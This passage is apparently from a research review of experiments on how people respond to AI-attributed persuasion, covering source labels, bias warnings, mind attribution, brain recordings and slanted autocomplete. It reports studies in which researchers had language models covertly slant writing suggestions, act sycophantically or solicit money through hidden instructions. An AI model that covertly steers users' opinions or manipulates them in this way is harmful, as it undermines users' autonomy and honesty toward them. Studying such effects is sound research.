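*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found the more favourable view of machines that Ballot and colleagues had expected. In four preregistered experiments with about 2,100 people in total, participants read a message opposing their position on an issue such as universal healthcare or gun control. The wording was the same whether the researchers credited it to an AI model or a human.

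In the first two experiments, higher ratings mean that participants saw more of the quality in question.

| Source named to participants | Bias | Informativeness | Intent to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT (second experiment) | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| A human expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was more informative, less biased and less intent on persuading them than either human source. They still saw some persuasive intent in ChatGPT, and rated that intent almost the same in both experiments. The gap in perceived intent between ChatGPT and the human source was three times as large in the second experiment, mainly because participants thought an expert was more intent on persuading them than a fellow participant was.

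The later experiments compared AI with humans whose agendas were easier to guess: a social media influencer writing about vaccination and an advocacy group writing about gun control. Participants were more open to the opposing position with the AI, and more willing to share the message. In the gun control experiment, they also felt warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 on a scale of warmth, compared with 36.0 for the advocacy group). An advocacy group exists to persuade people, so part of this difference may come from its stated purpose rather than its being human.

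A reader can also be open to a message without agreeing with it. A supporter of gun control may feel she gave the other side a fair hearing and still keep her opinion. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary, so their results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who found that an AI label made little difference to how much opinions changed.

### Arguing back

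Labels may have more influence in a conversation, because the reader can argue back. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments, run with S. Jung, in which a language model always argued against the participant's initial position on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was another person.

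Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. Their messages contained less explicit disagreement and fewer negations, contrasting words such as "but" and "however", and statements defending their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people see less point in arguing with an AI. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, but participants in pilot studies thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing also makes people think of reasons for their opinions, which helps them keep those opinions, so people who do not argue are easier to persuade.

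Seeing no point in arguing with a chatbot is different from failing to see its motive. A person may know that a chatbot wants her to exercise in the evening and still think it pointless to argue. If she let down her guard because she saw no motive, telling her about the motive should make her more resistant. If she did so because she thought arguing was pointless, she should become more resistant when told that the AI could change its mind.

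The researchers tested the second possibility. When participants heard that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more, and the AI's advantage over a supposedly human partner shrank. The same thing happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. In another experiment, participants read a message they could not answer, and the AI lost its advantage. That result fits the small effects of labels on written messages. Changing participants' goals gives stronger evidence than a correlation between arguing and resistance, because the researchers caused some people to argue more.

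People who believe an AI's position is hard-coded should be less persuaded by claims it makes without giving reasons, because such an AI resembles a source that always says "yes". But participants may have listened to its reasons without caring much where they came from.

The conspiracy experiments do not show the same pattern. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and expert groups in how often participants used words that connect arguments. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, people did not report arguing less, even silently, with the AI than with the supposed human. In both experiments, participants first explained their beliefs, so they had rehearsed their reasons before learning how the other side would argue. People may also defend a conspiracy theory against any opponent, while a disagreement about exercise is easy to drop.

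### A warning about political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gave people a reason to distrust a chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried over three rounds to persuade each participant to adopt the economists' view.

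Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no information or one of three warnings. The first warning said that AI systems may be biased but did not say in which direction. The second told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the left, so its answers might lean left, and told Democrats the same about the right. The third added true statements about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a real photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

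| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased, no direction given | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The percentages are relative to the fall among people who saw no warning, which was 1.20 points. With the strongest warning, the fall was 0.34 points smaller, or 28 percent, with an interval from 16 to 40 percent. Both partisan warnings had significantly larger effects than the general one. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34.4 percent completely reversed their view when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest warning.

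ChatGPT thus kept almost three-quarters of its influence even among people who had just read that it was biased against them. That share may be a little too high because no control group discussed something else, so the falls may include some drift back towards people's usual opinions, as in the experiment by Eder and colleagues. If drift accounted for 0.20 points of the fall in each group, the strongest warning would have removed 34 percent of ChatGPT's actual influence.

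DiGiuseppe and Robison then examined 2,010 of the conversations to see how the warnings changed what participants wrote. They had preregistered three possibilities: people might make less effort and write less, dismiss the chatbot's evidence, or produce counterarguments. Length can be measured by counting words, but argumentativeness has no natural unit, so they asked another model, GPT-5 mini, to read two transcripts at a time and decide which participant was more argumentative. They paired each transcript with 30 others chosen at random, which gave about 60,000 comparisons, and did the same for dismissiveness.

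A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these decisions into a score for each participant, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses. If participant A has score a and participant B has score b, the probability that A's transcript wins the comparison is

e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b)).

Two transcripts with equal scores each win half the time, and a transcript that scores one unit higher than its opponent wins about 73 percent of the time. A participant who beats other highly argumentative people therefore gets a higher score than someone who beats only mild ones. To carry uncertainty about the scores into the final estimates, the researchers drew ten plausible values for each person, repeated the analysis with each set and combined the results.

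After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of becoming more dismissive, but few people in any group were dismissive, so this result is less reliable. The pattern does not fit the idea that readers simply use a suspicious source as an excuse to stop thinking.

Random assignment shows that the warning increased arguing and reduced persuasion, but not that the arguing caused the resistance. People who remain unconvinced for another reason will also have more objections. Tomaino's experiments make the causal explanation more plausible, because encouraging people to argue reduced the AI's advantage without any suggestion of bias. The two studies also show that opposite views of a chatbot can lead to resistance, since participants argued both with one they thought was open to persuasion and with one they thought was on the other side.

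### An AI wrote this, or this source is against you

A warning about political bias indicates which way a text is likely to be wrong, but knowing that an AI wrote the text reveals little about this. A rational reader should therefore treat the two kinds of information differently.

In the earlier calculation, a reader who suspected that a source always said "yes" discounted its "yes", which fit the suspected slant, but not its "no". If she instead thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the source answers at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, she discounts both answers, because either could be random. A "yes" then raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.66 instead of 0.73, and a "no" lowers it to 0.31 instead of 0.22.

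By this reasoning, the general warning should have reduced persuasion somewhat. But DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate in their preprint that it made a difference of only 0.03 points on the 0–4 scale, with a standard error of 0.09. Participants may already have assumed that AI can be biased, in which case they learned nothing new from the warning. General warnings have also failed to reliably protect people who use biased writing assistants.

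The partisan warnings had an effect, but participants do not seem to have used them as the calculation implies they should. For example, a Democrat might believe that tax cuts pay for themselves and have just read that ChatGPT leans right. If ChatGPT then tells her that tax cuts lose revenue, it is arguing against its supposed slant, so she has no reason to discount what it says. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings still had an effect after accounting for whether the misconception fitted the participant's party. People may have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT was on the other side, and then resisted whatever it argued. This comparison is less precise than the main result, and some participants may not have known which party a claim about rents or tax revenue favours.

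Readers could also accept these warnings without believing that ChatGPT wanted to persuade them. The milder one said that training data might make ChatGPT "inadvertently" reflect a political outlook. The details about Altman came closer to suggesting a motive but added little to the effect. The experiment therefore shows what happens when readers think a source is partisan, which is not quite the same as thinking that it intends to influence them. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied motive more directly by telling users that a chatbot was caring, neutral or manipulative, but they were mainly interested in how trustworthy, empathetic and effective users then found it.

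An AI label can also mean different things to different readers, and their reactions may cancel out. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, participants who saw the AI label changed their minds more if they thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs (a correlation of 0.33), although they gave this opinion only after the conversation. Gallegos and colleagues found that older participants responded less to AI-labelled messages than to human-labelled ones, by about 3 points. The partisan warnings avoided this problem because the researchers matched them to each person's party. If everyone had read that ChatGPT leans left, Democrats might have trusted it more and Republicans less, and the average effect might have been close to zero.

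People's explanations suggest that the source matters more when they resist an argument than when they accept it. After one of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, 584 people whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them. Most credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned trustworthiness or expertise. Of the 474 whose belief had not fallen, some complained of thin evidence and others said the AI was untrustworthy or not objective. Both groups gave these explanations after the fact, and people may call a source biased because that is easier than admitting they can't answer its arguments.

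Only one of these studies varied both the type of source and its stated aim. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a political campaign contacting them about an issue they considered important. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade them.

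People found persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach and more threatening to their autonomy. They also expected less good to come of it, trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact. Using a chatbot instead of a human had similarly negative effects on these five outcomes in both countries. In Britain, the persuasive aim also made people less willing to take part in the conversation. Nobody had an actual conversation, so the experiment measured whether people approve of such campaigns, not whether the campaigns would change their minds. Someone who dislikes the idea of a political chatbot may still find its arguments convincing, but she may trust the campaign less before she hears them.

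Teaching people how language models work gives them more general knowledge about the source. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game in which players play the role of a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the replies that earn a higher reward. The game also shows them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

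The 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or recommended hotels, labeling some of them "Featured". Across the three situations, the players' odds of complying with the chatbot were 42 percent lower than the comparison group's. If, for example, half of the comparison group had complied, about 37 percent of the players would have. The estimate is imprecise, since the interval for the reduction runs from 1 to 66 percent.

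General distrust of AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because trust fell by similar amounts in both groups before they used the chatbot. Players may have learned to recognize the chatbot's tactics, as persuasion knowledge theory would predict. But the game taught them about model training and persuasion together, so the experiment cannot show whether understanding how a model works would have been enough on its own.

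## Measurements of whether readers see a mind behind the text

Readers may react differently to an AI label because they disagree about whether an AI is, for example, a very large autocomplete or something that understands them. These beliefs should affect readers who are working out what a speaker means, but not those who are following social scripts. Researchers have therefore asked people what they believe about the minds of language models, tried to change those beliefs, and recorded brain activity while people read.

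### Intelligence and experience

In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner analysed people's judgements of different minds and found two main dimensions. One was agency, the capacity to think, plan and control oneself, and the other was experience, the capacity to feel pain, pleasure or emotion. Asking whether ChatGPT has a mind therefore combines more than one question. The distinction is clearest for machines, since a person can believe that a chatbot reasons well and feels nothing.

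Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, compared how much intelligence and experience people attributed to ChatGPT with their willingness to take advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as planning, knowing and remembering, and their average rating was 59. The other ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, and their average was 12. When participants were asked separately whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 43 percent gave the lowest possible answer, and the average was 22.

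The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants. When it contradicted their answer, they switched 58 percent of the time.

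People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. In the preregistered analysis, each extra point of attributed intelligence was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more switching (interval 0.15 to 0.46). People who attributed more experience to it took less advice, but this association was weaker and its interval nearly reached zero. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and therefore unreliable on factual questions.

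For consciousness, the result depended on whether the researchers looked at what people said or at what they did.

| Measure of trust | Correlation with attributed consciousness |
|---|---|
| Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |
| Stated trust in its advice on the quiz | 0.11 |
| Share of conflicting advice taken | −0.10 |

People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more, but they did not follow its advice more. The data on advice-taking were roughly 50 times as likely if there was no correlation between believing ChatGPT might be conscious and following its advice as if there was a positive one.

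This may help to explain a seemingly inconsistent result in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Perceived competence predicted trust but not how human the model seemed, which fits the link between intelligence and advice-taking. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else thinks or feels) predicted both. So people may report more trust in a model that seems to have a warmer inner life, even if they would not rely on its answer to a factual question such as the population of Colombia.

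These correlations don't establish what causes what. Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may make people follow its advice, or people who have found it useful may conclude that it is intelligent. Participants gave similar ratings whether they rated ChatGPT before or after the quiz, so the quiz probably did not shape their views, but many had used chatbots long before the study, and that experience may have. Use of other AI products could also explain some of the correlations. People who often used social AI apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, while frequent users of voice assistants such as Siri took more of its advice.

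It is also unclear how much the intelligence ratings reflect the perception of a mind. Someone choosing between Colombia and Germany has good reason to listen to a source that "knows" and "remembers" things, but she could describe an encyclopedia that way too. The ratings may therefore capture an ordinary judgement of expertise, of the kind Hovland studied in the 1950s. The advice was also just a country's name, so participants had no reasons, tone or apparent motive to respond to. Colombatto and colleagues note that perceived emotions might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

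### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing how much people attribute a mind to language models changes their trust. The researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in computing to watch one of three videos, each just under five minutes long, or no video. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a short account of how models learn from data, but each was based on a different one of Dennett's three ways of predicting behaviour. The machine video explained the mechanism that generates text, the tool video described the tasks that models are good for, and the companion video presented models as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

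Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional ones rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Hardly anyone in any group thought that models had bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so its viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Most of them still rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale.

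Trust did not rise with mind attribution. Stated trust in models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the machine and no-video groups in between. Only the highest and lowest groups clearly differed, so the companion video may have lowered trust a little, or the tool video may have raised it.

Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 new participants to see whether the videos affected behaviour. Participants watched the videos, then answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Its replies were about 100 words long. Half gave the wrong answer and half contradicted themselves, in every combination. For example, when asked whether people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Theta might answer yes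 and then add that the area has a complete ban on scuba diving.

The companion video again raised attributions of mental capacities, but it did not make people rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta in 76.6 percent of cases after the companion video, 75.1 percent after the machine video, 74.4 percent after the tool video and 75.8 percent after no video. The interval around each figure extends about five points either way, so a small effect is still possible.

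At least two things could explain why a change in belief had so little effect on behaviour. First, the companion video made models seem both more intelligent and more emotional. If the correlations that Colombatto and colleagues found reflect causes, one of those changes would increase reliance and the other would reduce it. Second, using Theta may have undone part of the video's effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after the questions gave lower ratings (5.41) than those who rated them beforehand (5.83). A few self-contradicting answers may influence a user's view of a model's abilities more than a video does.

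People who watched the machine video, which explained how models generate text, were better at catching Theta's faulty replies but did not trust Theta less overall. They agreed with its self-contradicting replies 57 percent of the time and with its consistent ones 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 and 85 percent across all participants. In the first experiment, the video had not changed how much of a mind people attributed to models, so it seems to have worked by making people read more carefully rather than by making the model seem more mindless.

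The LLMimic game reduced compliance with a persuasive chatbot, but it taught players about both model training and persuasion, so either lesson could explain the effect. The machine video did not teach viewers about persuasion, so its result suggests that some knowledge of how models work may be enough to help readers spot bad text. However, Theta's only aim was to answer, and these readers would have less to notice in a persuasive message that does not contradict itself.

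### What a brain recording can show

Questionnaires record only what people are able and willing to report, so some researchers have looked for signs of mind attribution in the brain. They have mostly used electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes in a cap record voltages on the scalp. These voltages are a few millionths of a volt (microvolts) and come from large groups of brain cells that are active together.

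The brain's response to a single word is lost among its other activity. Researchers therefore show people dozens of words of the same kind, line up the recordings at the moment each word appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the word tends to cancel out, leaving a wave with peaks and dips. Most of these are named for their direction and rough timing. The P200 is a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the word appears, and the N400 is a negative one at about 400 milliseconds.

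A single wave means little by itself, so researchers compare the waves for two kinds of word, such as words that fit the context and words that do not. The difference is named after the signal in which it appears, such as the P200 effect or the N400 effect. The table lists the four relevant signals and the time windows that the two experiments below used for them.

| Signal | Time after the word | What researchers usually take it to reflect | Effect when the source was "AI" |
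|---|---|---|---|
| P200 | 150–300 ms | Early notice that a word does not fit | Smaller for irony |
| P600 | 450–900 ms | Effort to reinterpret the remark | Smaller for irony |
| N400 | 300–900 ms | Effort to fit a word's meaning to the context | Smaller for jokes |
| Late positive potential | 1,000–1,800 ms | Emotional response and evaluation | Larger for jokes |

The recording measures the timing directly, but the third column relies on earlier experiments that linked each signal to a mental process. Several processes can produce the same signal, so a smaller P600 alone does not show what a reader was thinking.

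### Irony from an AI companion

Rao and colleagues studied irony using EEG and a questionnaire. The 59 participants, native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23, read short exchanges in which one speaker described something and another replied. A reply about eating healthily, for example, followed a remark about either fried chicken or salad, so the words to which the researchers measured responses were identical whether they were ironic or sincere. The researchers scripted all the exchanges but told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. Each participant read 40 ironic and 40 sincere exchanges, mixed with 80 neutral ones.

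Afterwards, participants decided whether each reply fitted what came before and, if not, why the speaker had said it. They read 842 of the 1,200 mismatched replies (about 70 percent) as irony when they thought the speaker was human, and 634 of 1,160 (about 55 percent) when they thought it was an AI. They attributed about 39 percent of the AI's mismatched replies to a misunderstanding, compared with 15 percent of the human's.

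If readers had taken a full intentional stance toward the AI, they would have seen as much irony as with a human, and if they had taken none, they would have seen mostly misunderstandings. The result fell between these predictions. Readers still interpreted the AI's remarks as ironic more often than anything else, but less readily than a human's. The P200 and P600 effects were also smaller with the AI, so readers may have noticed the mismatch less at first and then put less work into finding a hidden meaning. Rao and colleagues call this combination a partial intentional stance. The P300, a signal that rises when something unexpected appears, was about the same in both groups, so participants probably paid similar attention.

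Once participants had decided that a remark was ironic, the source they had in mind did not affect how likely they were to see it as friendly or sarcastic. Doubt about the AI seems to have affected whether they saw an intention, but not which one.

Participants who chose "misunderstanding" may still have taken the intentional stance toward the AI. Someone who thinks that the AI misheard "fried chicken" as something wholesome may believe that it sincerely meant to pay a compliment. She would then be attributing an intention to it, as she might to a person still learning the language. The study therefore shows that readers expect less irony from an AI, but this could be either because they think it grasps context poorly or because they doubt that it has a mind. Rao and colleagues also suggest that the scripted dialogues may have sounded unnatural, and that participants may have been too polite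 to say that a human had misunderstood.

The brain data can also be interpreted in more than one way. Participants in the AI group had rated how sincere they thought AI was, and those who gave higher ratings showed smaller P200 and P600 effects. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that irony is easier to understand when its source seems sincere, but in the main comparison they take smaller effects to mean that readers attributed less intention. An earlier version of the paper described the sincerity result the other way round, with larger responses among people who saw AI as sincere, and concluded that these people processed AI's words more like a human's. The result also comes from only 29 people, but the statistical analysis treats their data as more than 130,000 largely independent observations, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

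### Jokes and conversations in a scanner

The same three researchers studied humour in a similar way in *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025). Fifty-seven Mandarin speakers read the set-ups of 90 puns, tried to guess each punchline, and then saw it. The researchers told one group that an AI companion was telling the jokes and the other group that a human was.

The groups found the jokes about equally funny. On a five-point scale, puns scored 1.94 points higher than ordinary phrases when they came from the AI and 1.63 points higher when from a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. The brain responses differed more. The N400 effect was 0.26 microvolts with the AI and 1.31 with the human, while the late positive potential was 2.68 microvolts with the AI and 0.27 with the human. Rao and colleagues suggest that readers expected little from an AI's jokes, so they spent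 less effort on the wordplay at first and then reacted more strongly when the joke worked.

The stronger late response grew over the course of the experiment, whereas a response caused by surprise at a funny AI might be expected to fade as participants got used to it. The two groups also differed in more than the label, since participants in the AI group first chatted with a real GPT-4 chatbot for three minutes. The main analysis did not allow for the possibility that puns affect some people's brain waves more than others'. In two other analyses of the same data, the margins of error were about five or six times as large, and the evidence for differences between AI and human was only moderate (p = 0.016 and 0.021, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant).

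An earlier experiment by this group suggests a simpler explanation for some of these findings. When readers thought a language model had written a sentence, nonsense produced a smaller N400 effect and grammatical errors produced a larger P600 effect. We would expect this if readers have learned that chatbots make things up but rarely make grammatical mistakes. Readers could respond this way without deciding whether a chatbot means anything by what it writes.

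Other researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which brain areas are working harder. It locates activity much better than EEG but follows it over seconds instead of milliseconds. Several studies since 2008 have found that some areas respond differently when people believe they are dealing with a human rather than a machine. These areas are active when people use theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that a computer could use activity in such areas to distinguish people reading a chatbot's words from people reading a person's, even though the readers' own ratings did not differ. But the chatbot's words were different from the person's, so the readers' brains may have been responding to the text and not to a belief about its author.

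Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes a study that avoids that problem by using the same AI, with the same instructions, as every conversation partner. Twenty-three people each held 40 spoken conversations while lying in a scanner, with some partners labelled as human and others as AI. Participants felt more connected to the partners they thought were human and rated those conversations as better. They also spoke more to those partners and used the filler word "like" more often. Surprisingly, they used more phrases about mental states with the partners labelled AI, so talking about thoughts and feelings may be a poor sign that the speaker believes the listener has them.

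Metzgar has not yet published this study or its brain results. The language differences are weak evidence. Only three of the 12 measures reached statistical significance, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.041, and some small differences will appear by chance in any set of 12. With 23 people in the scanner and about 30 in each EEG group, all of these experiments could also miss modest effects and overestimate the ones they find.

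None of the brain studies measured persuasion. Participants read jokes and remarks about lunch, or talked in a scanner, so the results concern how people understand words they attribute to an AI. A reader who is slow to see irony in a chatbot's reply might also be slow to see a sales pitch in it, and so be easier to persuade. Or she might give less weight to what the reply implies and be harder to persuade. Testing this would require measuring comprehension and opinion in the same people.

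### Mind attribution in simulated conversations

People also reveal how they see a chatbot in the way they write to it. Someone who asks "What do you think?" is treating the chatbot as something with opinions. In a simulation from November 2026, Yan and colleagues tried to measure this message by message. Language models played both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The researchers simulated the users so that they could assign them personality traits at random, which is impossible with real people.

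Yan and colleagues recorded who attributed a mind to whom. A user can attribute one to herself ("I'm feeling optimistic!") or to the assistant, and an assistant can attribute one to itself ("I think that's smart") or to the user. Two people labelled a small set of messages by hand and agreed closely. The researchers then had a language model label many more and trained a smaller program on those labels to cover the rest. The check against human judgement used only 30 messages of each kind, and the program found four of the six in which both people had seen a user attribute a mind to the assistant.

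On average, about 34 percent of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant, but the rate varied widely with the model playing the user. It was 17.8 percent for GPT-6-luna and 52.9 percent for OSim-8B, which its developers trained to imitate human behaviour. The rate varied little with the model playing the assistant (32.2 to 35.4 percent). OSim-8B also wrote the longest messages, with a median of 183 words compared with 56 for GPT-6-luna, and longer messages have more chances to include a phrase that counts as attributing a mind.

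The effects of personality varied just as much. Nine of the 13 traits raised mind attribution on average. Attachment anxiety, the worry that people close to you will abandon you, had the largest effect, raising it by 13.4 percentage points. This agrees with the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo that people who want social connection see more human characteristics in things. But the increase was 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did, and no trait had a significant effect with all four user models. Describing a user as very experienced with AI raised attribution about as much as describing her as inexperienced, so some effects may reflect how a model acts out a character description rather than how such people behave.

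Yan and colleagues also varied the assistant's behaviour. When they told it to be sycophantic, the share of its messages in which it presented itself as having a mind rose by 15.2 points, but users' attribution of a mind to it hardly changed. Giving the assistant facts about the user, as if it remembered earlier conversations, raised users' attribution by 3.2 points on average, and much of that increase came from users asking how it knew those facts. Within a conversation, users influenced the assistant more than it influenced them. The assistant was 10.9 points more likely to speak of its own mental states just after a user had treated it as having some, while the reverse effect was 2.1 points. Part of the larger effect arises because a question about someone's opinion invites an answer that begins with "I think".

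The measure captures wording, not belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that some people who talk about AI in this way are playing along, while a significant number may mean it. People in either group might ask "What do you think?", and so might someone following a social script without thinking about minds at all. When Yan and colleagues left out messages that asked for the assistant's view, the effect of attachment anxiety fell by about half.

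The finding that users ignored the assistant's style needs particular caution because the users were simulated. Yan and colleagues cite research that ran the same kind of study with both simulated and real users, and the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real users. A sycophantic assistant that calls itself delighted or hurt may therefore affect real people's beliefs about its mind, even though it barely affected the simulated users.

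## Writing assistants, summaries and advice that do not argue with the reader

People who let autocomplete finish a sentence, or ask a chatbot about a strike from a century ago, usually have no reason to look for a motive behind the text. A slant in it may therefore influence them without provoking the objections that an open argument would. In some experiments, researchers create the slant by instructing the model to pursue an aim that users do not see. In others, the slant comes from the model's training, or the model gives inconsistent advice that nobody planned.

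### Autocomplete with an opinion

Research on this kind of influence largely began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3 about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and could accept them word by word. The researchers slanted the suggestions with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. They had to repeat the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, because otherwise, if a participant argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions drifted towards that participant's opinion.

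Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effects on opinion were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, merely having help with writing cannot explain the results.

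In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 of them wrote about standardized tests in education, some with GPT-3.5 suggestions that the researchers had slanted in favour of testing. The other 1,097 wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked this second group for their opinions weeks earlier, and slanted GPT-4's suggestions liberal or conservative depending on the topic.

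A suggestion could contain a complete argument. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to the position in its suggestions, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. In the second experiment, the opinions of those who used the assistant shifted towards its suggestions, while the control group's did not.

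Few users noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had found that 10 percent of participants noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their opinion, compared with 30 percent when they contradicted it.

These questions measure awareness imperfectly. Someone who thinks a one-sided suggestion is correct may call it reasonable without having considered whether it is balanced. Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" participants' thinking and argument. A yes could mean that the assistant had supplied an example or that it had altered their opinion. About 34 percent of participants who already agreed with the assistant said yes, compared with 20 percent of those who disagreed, even though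 those who already agreed had less reason to change their minds.

### What the static list rules out

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the effect came simply from participants learning new arguments from the suggestions. In the first experiment, a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. Autocomplete had a larger effect than the list. According to the study's abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, making biased information easier to bring to mind does not fully explain the suggestions' effect.

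The comparison shows that reading the arguments once, in advance, does not have the same effect as writing with the assistant, but the arguments could still be the cause. A participant can skim a list and forget most of it before she starts to write, whereas suggestions appear repeatedly beside her cursor, fit the sentence she is working on, and arrive when she is looking for something to say. The same argument may persuade her more when she meets it this way.

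Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mental process, and named three candidates. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something one does not believe, which a person can reduce by changing her opinion. The second is self-perception, in which she infers her opinion from her own behaviour, for example concluding that she thinks tests are fair because she has just written that they are. The third is biased scanning, in which writing in favour of one side keeps that side's arguments in her mind when she answers the survey.

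About 30 percent of the participants with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions. They are a useful test because they wrote every word themselves, and Dolan reports that even their opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci says only that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean just that the average counts them. If their opinions did not move at all, the others could still have produced the average shift of half a point by moving about 0.7 points. This group is also not directly comparable with the control group, because people choose whether to accept suggestions, and Jakesch and colleagues found that those who already agree with the assistant accept more of them.

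*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied how an assistant's suggestions enter people's writing. The researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their sessions to them. Writers with the assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. The researchers estimate that these writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions. Several interviewees said a suggestion had appeared while they were forming a sentence, and they had started checking whether they agreed with it instead of continuing their own thought.

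Participants who saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had almost four times the odds of mentioning it in their final post. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only words the participants had typed themselves. Part of this association must arise because the model wrote its suggestions to continue the participant's text, so someone who had begun to write about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. The comparison between assistants avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

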